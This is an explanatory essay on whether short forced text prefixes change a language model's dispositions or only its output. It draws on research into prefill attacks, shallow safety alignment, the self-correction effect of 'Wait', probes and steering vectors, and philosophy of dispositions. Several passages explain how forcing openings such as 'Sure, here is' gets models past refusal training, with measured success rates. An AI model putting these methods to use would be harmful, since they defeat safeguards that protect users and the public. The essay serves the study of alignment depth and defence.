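# Do tiny forced text prefixes change a language model's dispositions or only its surface behaviour?

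## What a forced prefix is and what would count as changing a disposition

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software that runs the model draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This loop produces chat answers and the written reasoning that many current models generate before they answer.

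A forced prefix is text that someone else inserts into a model's output and that the model must continue from. Anyone who controls the software can do this, because the model's earlier words are part of its input. Even a very short prefix can have a large effect. A model whose answer has to start with "Sure, here is" will often comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Adding the word "Wait" when the model is about to end its written reasoning sometimes leads it to correct its answer.

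The most modest reading of these effects is that the forced words select one of many continuations the model could always have written. Stronger readings are that the words activate an ability the model rarely uses, or that they change its internal state so that it treats other requests differently too. Which reading is right affects what we can conclude about how deep safety training goes, and whether a forced answer is evidence of anything about the unforced model.

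### How a prefix enters the text

A chat model receives a conversation as a single long string. Software joins the turns and adds formatting tokens that mark where each turn starts and whose it is. The tokens that open the model's own turn are called the assistant header. Developers take a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it further on conversations in this format until the text it produces after an assistant header reads like a helpful assistant's. The computation has no separate record of who wrote each token, so a token in the assistant's turn has the same effect whether the model produced it or a person typed it.

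Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, put the difference between free and forced text into two lines. Call the request x and the token at step t of the answer yₜ. In ordinary generation the software draws each token from

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

A prefill is a forced prefix at the very start of the answer or of the written reasoning. It replaces the first k draws with fixed tokens ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ, so that the first free token comes from

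P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ),

or, for short, P(y | request, prefix).

P is the same function in both lines. Had the model happened to draw those k tokens unaided, the probabilities for the next one would be identical. All that forcing removes is the need to draw the opening in the first place. Take some invented numbers: a model opens its reply to a certain request with a certain phrase once in 10,000 tries, and after that phrase it complies nine times in ten. Left alone, it complies by this route about nine times in 100,000. With the phrase forced, it complies nine times in ten, although every conditional probability in the model is what it was before. (If safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer, which is the idea of shallow alignment, then the low odds of that opening were most of the protection.)

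The prefix can also be something the model would almost never write. Training seldom covers such off-policy text, so how the model behaves after it may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Some models may even be able to tell that words attributed to them came from outside, an ability called prefill awareness.

Forced prefixes come in several forms, depending on where the words go:

- An answer opening. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a harmless one in its documentation for earlier versions. The user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the developer supplies an answer that first disclaims having one and then breaks off at "it would be green because". The model has to supply reasons for green.
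- A reasoning opening. Somebody asks for 17 × 24, and the written reasoning already begins "I'll split 24 into 20 and 4". The model carries on from there, though it might have chosen another method.
- "Wait" at the end of reasoning. The model has added up a shopping bill and is about to close its reasoning. The software suppresses the closing marker and appends "Wait". This is one half of budget forcing, which controls the length of reasoning by cutting it off or by adding such a word. "Wait" and "Hmm" are reflection tokens, since they usually open a re-check.
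- An inserted header. Halfway through a packing list, the software inserts a fresh assistant header, so that the next token stands where a new answer would begin. The insertion adds no content at all, only a change of position.

### Weights, state and output

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training sets. Generating text uses the weights without changing them, so a forced prefix can't alter them or affect another conversation through them. Training a model on text with forced prefixes, however, does change the weights.

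The internal state is what the model computes from its weights and the text. The model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each layer, and it uses the activations of earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The output is just the tokens the model generates.

A forced prefix changes a model's output by definition, and it changes the model's internal state because different tokens produce different activations. The useful question is whether it changes particular information that the state carries. Suppose a developer makes a model begin its reply with "Yes, that sum is right" when the sum is wrong. The model might go on to defend the sum while its activations still carry the information that the sum is wrong, or its activations might change to represent the sum as right. Both cases can produce the same text, so telling them apart requires examining the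 model's internals.

The simplest way to read a property from a model's activations is with a probe, which is a small classifier. To build one for "this request is harmful", researchers run the model on many harmful and harmless requests and record the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a vector w and a number b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for the harmful requests and near 0 for the others, where σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They can then compare the probe's readings with and without a forced prefix. Nearly all current language models process text strictly from left to right, so the activations at the request's tokens cannot depend on a prefix that comes after them. A probe placed there will give the same reading with or without the prefix, so only readings at or after the forced words can test the prefix's effect. A probe shows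 that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to choose its words. A probe fitted on ordinary conversations may also be inaccurate on text with a strange opening.

Researchers can test for causation with steering vectors, which are directions they add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. In a common recipe, they average the activations over cheerful text and subtract the average over gloomy text to get a vector v. During generation they replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the output turns cheerful, that direction influences behaviour, even though the text and weights were left unchanged. The same method can help test how a prefix works. If a forced opening moves the activations along v, and adding v alone produces the same behaviour, then the opening plausibly works by shifting the model's internal state.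 This is not proof, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A large α can also push the activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, where the output tends to become incoherent.

### The packed glass

None of these instruments determines what would count as a changed disposition, a question philosophers have argued about for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a glass as having a disposition to shatter when struck. The glass has that disposition even if nobody ever strikes it. Likewise, a language model's disposition is what it tends to do across a range of circumstances, including ones that nobody has observed.

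The obvious definition of a disposition is a conditional, but it has well-known counterexamples, and the best of them closely fits the case of forced prefixes. On this definition, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Likewise, a model is disposed to refuse a request if and only if it would refuse when asked. A successful forced prefix would therefore remove the disposition, since the model does not refuse with the prefix in place.

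Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of the Colors*, describes a fragile cup with packing inside it. When a cup breaks, a few bonds give way, then the cup deforms, then many bonds give way and it shatters. The packing prevents the deformation, so the cup would survive a blow even though it is still fragile. The packing masks the cup's fragility. Johnston defines a mask as something outside the object and the circumstances of the test that causes a result incompatible with the usual one. He also describes the reverse, a mimic. A gold chalice is not fragile, but an angel has resolved to shatter it if anyone drops it, so its breaking would not be evidence that gold is fragile.

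Masks and mimics leave the object as it was, but other interventions change it. In another of Johnston's cases, the angel makes a fragile cup shatterproof just before the blow lands. C. B. Martin's 1994 example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is a device wired to a dead electrical cable. The device senses an approaching conductor and makes the cable live in time for the contact. On its reverse cycle, it makes a live cable dead. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) gives a more ordinary example. Glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, which changes the glass itself in a way that packing does not.

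On Lewis's revised definition, a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property which, if the thing kept it for long enough, would join with the stimulus to cause the response. Lewis supports this with the example of a sorcerer who watches over one glass from a production line, ready to toughen it by a spell the instant anything strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of the other glasses, which are fragile, so it is fragile too, although it would not break if struck.

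Much of this applies to forced prefixes. An opening is a mask if it prevents a refusal while whatever produces refusals stays active inside the model. The favourite-colour example looks like a mimic because the preference for green came from the developer, though the model's reasons for it may be fluent. A forced "Wait" would also be a mimic if the text after it looked like a re-check but involved no actual checking. Further training is the nearest thing to annealing.

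The analogy fits less well when we have to decide what counts as the object. If the object is the model's weights, no prefix ever changes a disposition, because two copies with the same weights are duplicates and, by Lewis's principle, duplicates have the same dispositions. That is true but not very informative. If the object is the running model, meaning the weights and current state together, two copies in the middle of differently prefixed conversations are no longer duplicates and may well differ in what they would do next. Whether a prefix changes a disposition is therefore an experimental question only for the running model.

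Johnston's masks are external to the object, as packing is, and philosophers dispute whether an object can contain its own mask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sungho Choi denies this for dispositions such as fragility, and lists half a dozen critics of his view. Refusal training might be an internal mask on a base model's tendency to continue any text. The prefix "Sure, here is" would then remove a mask from a disposition to comply. But the observed behaviour would also fit the description that the prefix masks a disposition to refuse.

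Some philosophers, including Choi and Lars Gundersen, would not call the packing a mask. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, rather than simply disposed to break when struck. Lewis suspects that the two descriptions differ only in "styles of book-keeping", and that seems about right for experiments on models. "Disposed to refuse, but masked" and "disposed to refuse when nobody has written the opening" lead to the same predictions, provided the researcher reports behaviour both with and without the forced opening.

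David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This account suits language models better than the all-or-nothing definitions do, because it lets dispositions come in degrees, and a model that samples its words gives different responses with different frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is very hard to say what the proportions are proportions of, and how much each case should weigh. The same difficulty arises for models, because a refusal rate can be measured over ordinary conversations or over conversations with forced openings, and someone has to decide which rate the word "disposition" refers to.

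### Four tests

The glass cases suggest what to look for without first settling that dispute.

Masking a disposition leaves its inner basis in place, so it makes sense to ask whether a forced prefix changes the model's internal judgement, meaning what probes and similar methods can read from its activations. If the model complies after the prefix while a well-placed probe still classifies the request as harmful, the prefix has probably overridden that judgement without changing it. If the probe's reading also changes, more than the wording has changed.

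Packing protects a cup only while it is there, so we might ask whether a forced prefix's effect lasts after the prefix ends. The forcing stops at token k, but the words remain in the text that the model reads at every later step. If we delete them and start again, the old behaviour returns automatically because the weights are the same, so we learn nothing from that experiment. We learn more by continuing the conversation and looking at later sentences, or at the next turn, where the model opens its own answer.

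Most metaphysicians accept that one disposition can show itself in many ways. A fragile object, for example, may break when struck and crack when twisted or shaken. If a forced prefix has made a model more compliant or more careful, the change should therefore appear in other tasks too. To test this, a model that was forced to approve a wrong sum could next be asked a spelling question. Laxity about spelling would suggest a general shift, but it could also arise because a model that continues careless text tends to produce more careless text. Spread to new conversations would be stronger evidence than spread across topics within one conversation, but it can happen only if the prefix was used in training.

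The last test is whether the model returns to its usual behaviour when it can, as a fragile cup breaks when struck without its packing. The model needs room to change course, and some prefixes leave more room than others. After "it would be green because", the model has to give a reason to complete the sentence grammatically, so a retraction must wait at least until the sentence ends. Lewis also points out that some dispositions work through a process that takes time. A refusal two paragraphs into a forced answer is still a refusal, and a study that scores only the first sentence will miss it.

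The results can conflict. A prefix could leave the probe reading unchanged yet affect the output for pages, only because later text tends to stay consistent with earlier text. That would be neither a clean mask nor a changed disposition in Lewis's sense, and is best reported as a mixed result.

### Where it is still possible to force a prefix

Anyone who runs a model's generation loop can insert text into its response. Every user of an open-weight model can do this, because the developer publishes the weights for download. Struppek and colleagues say these models natively support prefilling, since a person running one locally controls the first tokens of the response. That person can also read and edit the activations, which probes and steering vectors require.

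With closed models, the company decides whether developers can prefill responses, and Anthropic has changed its position on this. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic recommended prefilling to skip preambles, enforce an output format or keep Claude in character, and advised that "a little prefilling goes a long way". Even then, prefilling did not work with extended thinking, Claude's mode of written reasoning, so developers could force the opening of an answer but not the opening of the reasoning.

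Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that the company withdrew prefilling starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview. If a request to one of these models ends in a partly written assistant message, the API rejects it with a 400 (invalid request) error. Older models still support prefilling. The document explains that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It lists avoiding needless refusals as one of those uses, and says that Claude now refuses more appropriately and that a clear request should be enough.

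For interrupted answers, Anthropic tells developers to quote the unfinished text in the user's message and ask the model to continue. This is not a forced prefix as defined here, because the quoted text, even if its wording matches a prefill, is in the user's turn, and the model starts its own turn right after the header. Developers can still place assistant messages earlier in a conversation, so they can show Claude a past turn that it never wrote.

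The restriction was still in force in December 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same error for prefilled messages on both models. It also describes an added check for cases where a developer edits earlier messages and then sends the model's later reasoning back with them. By default the interface returns an error, but on another setting it drops the reasoning and continues. Outside researchers who want to force a prefix therefore have to use open-weight models, older Claude models, or another company's model where the interface allows it. If they also want to see the activations, in practice they have to use open-weight models.

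## The view that a forced opening only selects a continuation

On the simplest account, a forced prefix changes very little in the model. Any request has many possible continuations, some refusing and some complying, and safety training makes the model far more likely to begin with a refusal. Forcing the response to begin with "Sure" steers it toward a compliant continuation that was already possible.

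Much of the case for this view goes back to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared two chat models, built on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base models. Both families are several generations old, so the numbers don't describe current models, but researchers still debate the paper's diagnosis.

One experiment reversed the usual method by forcing refusals on models that had never had safety training. GPT-4 judged that the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Forcing only "I apologize" left them at about 14%, which makes sense because those words can lead to many things besides a refusal. Base models' training data contains many refusals, so they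 can continue one that has been started for them. A chat model therefore needs to learn little more than how to begin a refusal. The chat versions of Llama and Gemma began more than 96% of their answers to the same instructions with one or two stock phrases.

The researchers then measured where the chat models differed from their base models. They took a set of harmful answers, fed the same text to both models of a pair, and compared the predictions for each next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at position k is

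Dₖ = Σᵥ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) is the chat model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two predictions agree exactly. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once some of a harmful answer was on the page, the chat model predicted the rest much as its base model did. Behaviour followed the same pattern. With five tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the Llama chat model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens 57.0%, up from almost never.

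A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence because it manipulates the opening during training. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on a hundred harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed most. When Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on later tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%. The model still refused most harmful requests when its openings changed little, even though its later predictions had much more freedom to change.

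The same profile appears in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a divergence between the base and chat models of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 later on. They then amplified the remaining difference by penalising, at each step, the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. Harmful answers after a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This suggests that the later predictions probably still lean towards safety, but too weakly to determine the text on their own.

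### Why training would concentrate on the opening

The training data explains part of this. People writing example answers by hand wouldn't naturally begin to comply and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, as Qi and colleagues point out, because it scores answers that the model itself produces. Once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, training hardly ever penalises what the model would write after a compliant opening. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found another bias in data that ranks one answer above another, where what distinguishes the preferred answer is often in its early tokens.

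In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a more ambitious explanation, meant to hold even when the training text covers whole answers from start to finish. It rests on what they call autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in the direction the text is already going. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of texts if, for every text in the set and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume that this holds for the answers used in safety training, both refusals and harmful answers. For instance, after "I cannot fulfill your", the word "request" is close to certain.

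Confident predictions are hard to change through training because of how a model produces probabilities. It first computes a score zᵥ for every token, then converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, pᵥ = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ). The matrix A = diag(p) − ppᵀ shows how much each probability changes when each score changes. The sum of its squared entries is at most 1 − p², where p is now the probability of the expected token. If p is above 1 − ε, that sum is below 2ε, so when p is already 0.999, small changes to the scores barely affect it.

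The weights affect the probabilities only through the scores. So if C is the fastest rate at which a change in the weights can move the scores, the probabilities at late positions move at a rate below C√(2ε). The next step is to put this into the training objectives. Supervised fine-tuning raises log p for each token of a model refusal, and each late token then contributes a gradient of at most

C√(2ε) / (1 − ε).

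When ε is near zero, nearly all of the learning signal comes from the early tokens. The same limit applies to both answers in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected one. This matters for the forced "Sure" because there is little need for training to make the later tokens of a refusal more likely, and it is also hard for training to make the later tokens of a harmful answer less likely.

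Lyu and colleagues extend this analysis beyond the first training step by induction. They show that predictions for the late tokens become only slightly less certain with each step, so the gradients at those tokens stay small and the predictions stay close to the base model's. The proof requires a cap on the number of steps multiplied by their size, so it covers only training that doesn't move the weights very far.

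The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the next token is nearly certain. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, using the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probability of the actual next token climbed steeply after the first positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They acknowledge that this supports only a "soft" version of the assumption, and argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended prose, where many wordings would do. That is a fair point about language, but it does little to support the theorem, because at ε = 0.5 the bound on the squared sensitivities is 1, which every probability distribution satisfies.

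The derivative of log p with respect to a token's own score is 1 − p, so training pushes less on tokens that are already probable. An opening token with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, while a later token with a probability of 0.99 gets 0.01, which is the lopsided training that the theorem describes. If the later token's probability were 0.5, it would get a push of 0.5, about half as much as the opening token. This simpler calculation suggests that training would then favour the opening without being confined to it.

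Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the model predicts each token confidently. Let hₜ be the expected harmfulness of the finished answer given its first t tokens, averaged over the ways the model might continue. Young proves that position t contributes to the training gradient only to the extent that the choice of token there changes hₜ. The contribution is the covariance between hₜ and the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen token. If the first few tokens settle whether an answer is harmful, the later positions contribute exactly zero. This holds even if a refusal could continue in many different wordings, each fairly improbable, as long as all of them are harmless.

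This fits the measured probabilities better, but it has a gap. A model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the opening can shift later predictions even if the later positions contribute no gradient. Young infers "no change" from "no gradient" as if each position had its own parameters. The bound from Lyu and colleagues avoids this problem because it limits how far any small change to the weights can move a confident prediction, wherever the change comes from. Together, the two arguments make a concentration on early tokens unsurprising, but neither shows that it has to be as extreme as in the old Llama results.

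Young's stronger claim, that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well one optimises them, looks too strong as a guide to practice. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly ordinary DPO and a staged version suppress the tokens of unsafe answers. With the staged version, average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that a method that trains safety through the model's reasoning produces a divergence from the base model that stays high deep into the text on safety data. Common training methods seem to tend towards shallow alignment unless developers counteract it, for example by training models to recover from a bad start.

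### An example with two branches

Suppose that a model receives a request it ought to refuse. In 98% of its answers it opens with a refusal and sticks to it. In 0.5% it opens with "Sure", and after that it complies 95% of the time. The remaining 1.5% open in some other way and, to keep things simple, never comply. All these numbers are invented. The overall chance of compliance is a sum over openings o:

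P(comply | x) = Σₒ P(o | x) · P(comply | x, o) = 0.005 × 0.95 = 0.00475.

The model therefore complies in about one answer in 210, and most testers would call it safe. Forcing "Sure" raises the probability of that opening from 0.005 to 1, so compliance rises to 95%, a two-hundredfold increase. The probability of complying after "Sure" was already 95%, but testers would rarely have seen it because so few answers began that way.

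Qi and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The complete answer would then have probability 0, but forcing its first token would still make the model produce the rest.

Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models from six providers, and each gave harmful answers after at least some forced openings.

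If forcing only selects a branch, a model should sometimes reach the same branch by chance without it. In the invented case, asking 115 times without forcing would give a 42% chance of at least one compliant answer. Struppek and colleagues ran this kind of control, with 115 unforced answers per request, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 complied at least once on 83% of the harmful requests. Several other models complied on far fewer requests, so the chance of reaching the branch without forcing depends a good deal on the model.

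Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) look more closely at these lucky cases in *SHALLOWDEFEND*. They prompted models to assess the user's intent, write down a decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then reply. Without any forcing, they sampled 1,248 answers to harmful requests from Llama 3.1 8B under various sampling settings. A few answers had COMPLY where the model's most likely decision was REFUSE, and about two-thirds of those led to harmful replies. Practically none of the answers that stayed with REFUSE did. A decision word that turns up by chance thus has much the same consequences as an inserted one. The comparison isn't quite clean, because COMPLY may have turned up on the requests the model was most inclined to answer anyway.

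Branching also occurs outside safety. Bigelow and colleagues proposed in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) that a single token can send a text towards a dramatically different outcome, and they found such tokens in GPT-3.5's output, some of them just space characters. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) mapped these forks in much finer detail. They had two 8-billion-parameter models write out one line of reasoning per question for 100 multiple-choice questions, then generated 200 new continuations from each token or sentence. The distribution of final answers stayed stable or drifted slowly over long stretches, then changed abruptly at a few points, sometimes after a single token. Most of the smaller fluctuations were sampling noise. This experiment is good evidence that one ordinary word can determine where a text goes, though it only covers short answers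 by small models.

These forks all involve words that the model had a reasonable chance of writing, since Bigelow and colleagues followed only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%. A forced prefix can be much less likely than that, and the selection view is much more plausible for a natural "Sure" than for a paragraph of strange text. Saying that a model "could have written" a prefix is uninformative when the odds were one in a trillion, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the model technically could have written any string.

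### Are the conditional probabilities the disposition?

A critic can accept all of the arithmetic and still object to the word "only", because how likely a model is to comply after "Sure" is itself one of its dispositions, whether or not anyone observes it. Suppose a second invented model has the same openings as the first but complies after "Sure" only 10% of the time. Without a forced opening, it complies with one request in 2,000. A test with 330 requests would probably turn up one or two compliant answers from the first model and none from the second, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. Yet the second model is plainly less disposed to comply, and its weak response to "Sure" is perhaps a more interesting fact about it than its refusal rate.

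Real models do differ in this way. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, a generic "Sure" succeeded on average 19.6% of the time across six recent models or configurations, far below the invented 95%. Something in those models usually brings the text back to a refusal.

The best evidence that training can affect this comes from another experiment by Ma and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train models in the assess, decide and reply format, then compared them under the same prompt with untrained copies, which were ordinary chat models without this extra training. On 104 harmful requests, each the last turn of a longer conversation, the researchers overwrote the decision and let the model write the reply. A forced REFUSE made the untrained copies safe every time, much as a forced apology had worked on the old base models, while a forced COMPLY made them far less safe. The trained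 models stayed far safer than the untrained copies after a forced COMPLY, and one trained version of Llama was about as safe as when it made its own decision. If training had changed only which decision the model picks, the trained models should have dropped to the same level as the untrained copies, so it must also have changed the reply that follows the decision. The training used a special format, so the result doesn't tell us how much ordinary safety training does the same.

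A defender of the selection view can fairly reply that the view is about what forcing does, while the critic's examples are about what training did beforehand. The tendencies behind both the 95% and the 10% were in place before anyone typed "Sure". Forcing the word reveals which kind of model one has, much as striking a glass reveals whether it is fragile. The defender does have to give up the stronger claim that an unchanged base model lies behind every refusal. That claim was only approximately true even of the Llama-2 chat model, which stopped short of harmful content in 43% of cases with forty tokens of a harmful answer already written.

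But this reply would make the view true by definition, because no input changes a model's conditional probabilities, just as none changes its weights. The view is informative about "Sure" in particular only if it includes a further claim, that the forced word redirects the text but leaves the model's other judgements unchanged. Compliance rates and divergence curves can't test that claim, but measuring activations can. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm is still readable deep into a harmful answer.

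## The view that a forced word switches on an ability the model already has

On this second view, a forced word changes the model's reasoning as well as its wording, but gives it no new ability. "Sure" determines what kind of answer follows, but "Wait" determines much less, since it doesn't indicate where a mistake is or even that there is one. If a model continues from "Wait" by replacing a wrong total with the right one, it must have worked out the right total, presumably with a calculation it could already do.

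The idea goes back at least to 2022, when Kojima and colleagues found that starting an answer with "Let's think step by step" made models much better at arithmetic problems, without any worked examples. The best case for it now comes from Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which tests whether a model that leaves a mistake uncorrected could have corrected it.

### The same error in two places

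Tsui presents each error in two ways. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's own turn already contains "The answer is 3." The model can then continue or stop. In the other version, the same wrong answer is in the user's message, and the model replies in a new turn. If the model corrects the error only in the second version, it had the knowledge to correct it in the first. Tsui calls the gap between the two the self-correction blind spot:

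blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's turn / accuracy when it is in the user's turn).

Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. Suppose a model fixes 80 of 100 errors in the user's turn, but only 20 of the same 100 in its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. If appending "Wait" raises the second number from 20 to 60, the blind spot falls by two-thirds, to 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. Because the measure is a ratio, a much weaker model that fixes 4 of 100 errors in the user's turn and 1 of 100 in its own also scores 0.75.

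Tsui tested 14 open-weight chat models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer on three sets of errors: 286 wrong answers to trivial questions, 1,313 school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 solutions to harder maths problems that contained real mistakes by language models. The average blind spot was 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, two closed models that accepted prefilled answers. Four of the open models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic puzzles and object-tracking tasks, so the effect isn't limited to arithmetic.

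### Adding one word

Tsui next appended a single word after the error in the model's turn. "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These are the average accuracies:

| Condition | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn, nothing added | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, with "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
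| The same, with "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, with "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

The trivial questions are weak evidence for a hidden ability. Half of them have only two possible answers, as in "Which one is smaller, 1 or 2?", so a model led to doubt "2" has little left to work out. The school maths results are more convincing because rejecting a wrong total doesn't reveal the right one. A model that goes from 18% to 80% on those problems must be doing real calculations after "Wait", not just writing what looks like a re-check.

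Every item in this experiment contains an error, though, so a model that withdrew correct answers just as readily would score no worse. Recent models do sometimes introduce errors when asked to review their work. In *SIRIS* (2026), models reviewed choices they had made using a faulty simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. Those models received the request for a review in a new turn, which may not have the same effect as a forced word.

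The other gap is the lack of a neutral word for comparison. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) tested several by appending various words and symbols to flawed maths solutions. With Gemma3-4B, "Wait" led to 58.7% correct answers, against an average of 33.5% for "#", "%" and an end-of-text marker. With Qwen2.5-3B the difference was much smaller, 36.0% against 29.5%. "Then" did better than "Wait" on the Qwen model, at 46.2%, although it doesn't express doubt. "Answer", which pushes the model to conclude at once, lowered accuracy to 3.7%. For that model, being able to continue reasoning seems to matter more than any suggestion of an error.

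*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, helps separate these effects. The researchers used base models at various stages of their initial training. They gave the models solutions with planted errors, followed by nothing, by "Wait", or by "Wait, I made a mistake". On a set of school maths problems, accuracy with "Wait" fitted a simple mixture:

accuracy with "Wait" = e · a + (1 − e) · b.

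Here e is how often the model explicitly acknowledges an error after "Wait", a is its accuracy after the full admission, and b is how often it recovers without comment when nothing is added. With invented values of 0.4 for e, 0.7 for a and 0.3 for b, accuracy is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. On this account, "Wait" makes an explicit re-check more likely, and the re-check then succeeds about as often as it does after the full admission.

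That is very close to the selection view, since the word makes one kind of continuation more likely. The latent-ability view adds that this continuation contains a calculation that finds an answer the earlier text didn't have. It also predicts that the ability should be there before any training in self-correction. The Essential AI results support this, because accuracy generally rose over the course of the base models' initial training.

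Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, got a similar result with a small base model from the Qwen2.5 family. On its own, the model re-examined its work in only 0.6% of cases. When they gave it a trained reasoning model's reasoning up to the point where that model had written "wait", it began to re-examine the work in 18.6% of cases. This is weaker evidence, because a base model might write "wait" just by continuing the borrowed style, and the 18.6% figure doesn't measure how many errors it fixed.

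### Why a model would leave the ability unused

Tsui's explanation is that the data used to train chat models as assistants contains few self-corrections. Tsui counted correction words, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm", in several public training sets. In five ordinary sets, the median example had none, and at least 95% of examples had at most one. In two large collections of reasoning-model text, the medians were 30 and 170. People who write example answers tend to remove their false starts, much as they don't write answers that begin to comply and then refuse.

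Tsui tested this explanation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces that included self-corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0%. This ratio can also improve when a model gets worse at correcting the user, and that happened to some extent, with accuracy on school maths errors in the user's turn falling from 65.2% to 55.6%. But accuracy on errors in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, so most of the improvement came from better self-correction. The training seems to have taught the model a general habit of going back over what it had written. It probably didn't teach the maths the model needed, because more than 98% of the traces weren't about mathematics.

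Models trained to reason at length have little or no blind spot, and a few do slightly better with errors in their own turn. On Tsui's three test sets, "Wait" brought some ordinary models close to the accuracy of reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.8%. Qwen3-32B can run with or without written reasoning. Without it, "Wait" raised accuracy from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with reasoning on.

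### Two routes to a correction

The two versions of each error also let Tsui look for the difference inside the model. Tsui recorded the activations h at the last token of the error in both versions, then averaged the difference over many examples:

d = average of (h in the model's turn − h in the user's turn).

Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction and uses it as a steering vector. Subtracting it from the activations should make an error in the model's turn look more like one in the user's turn. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, subtracting three times d at one layer raised accuracy on school maths errors in the model's turn from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random direction of the same length left accuracy at 1.9%, and the opposite direction reduced it to zero. The same vector also worked on the other two sets of errors, so its effect isn't specific to school maths.

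The direction clearly has a causal effect, but 25.8% is far below the 65.2% that Llama reached when the error was in the user's turn. As Tsui points out, the error's role and its position relative to the turn markers always changed together. Either could be responsible, so the result doesn't show that the model represents who wrote the text.

"Wait" corrected many errors while barely moving the activations along d. Tsui projected the change that "Wait" causes onto d, which expresses it on the same scale as the steering strength. The result was −0.09 for Llama and −0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B, whereas the steering experiment had used −3. Tsui concludes that "Wait" works by a route nearly independent of d, probably through associations from the initial training, where words like "Wait" often come before a second look. This explanation is plausible but largely unexplored. The measurement covers one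 layer in two fairly small models, and it rules out movement along d as the mechanism without showing how "Wait" does work.

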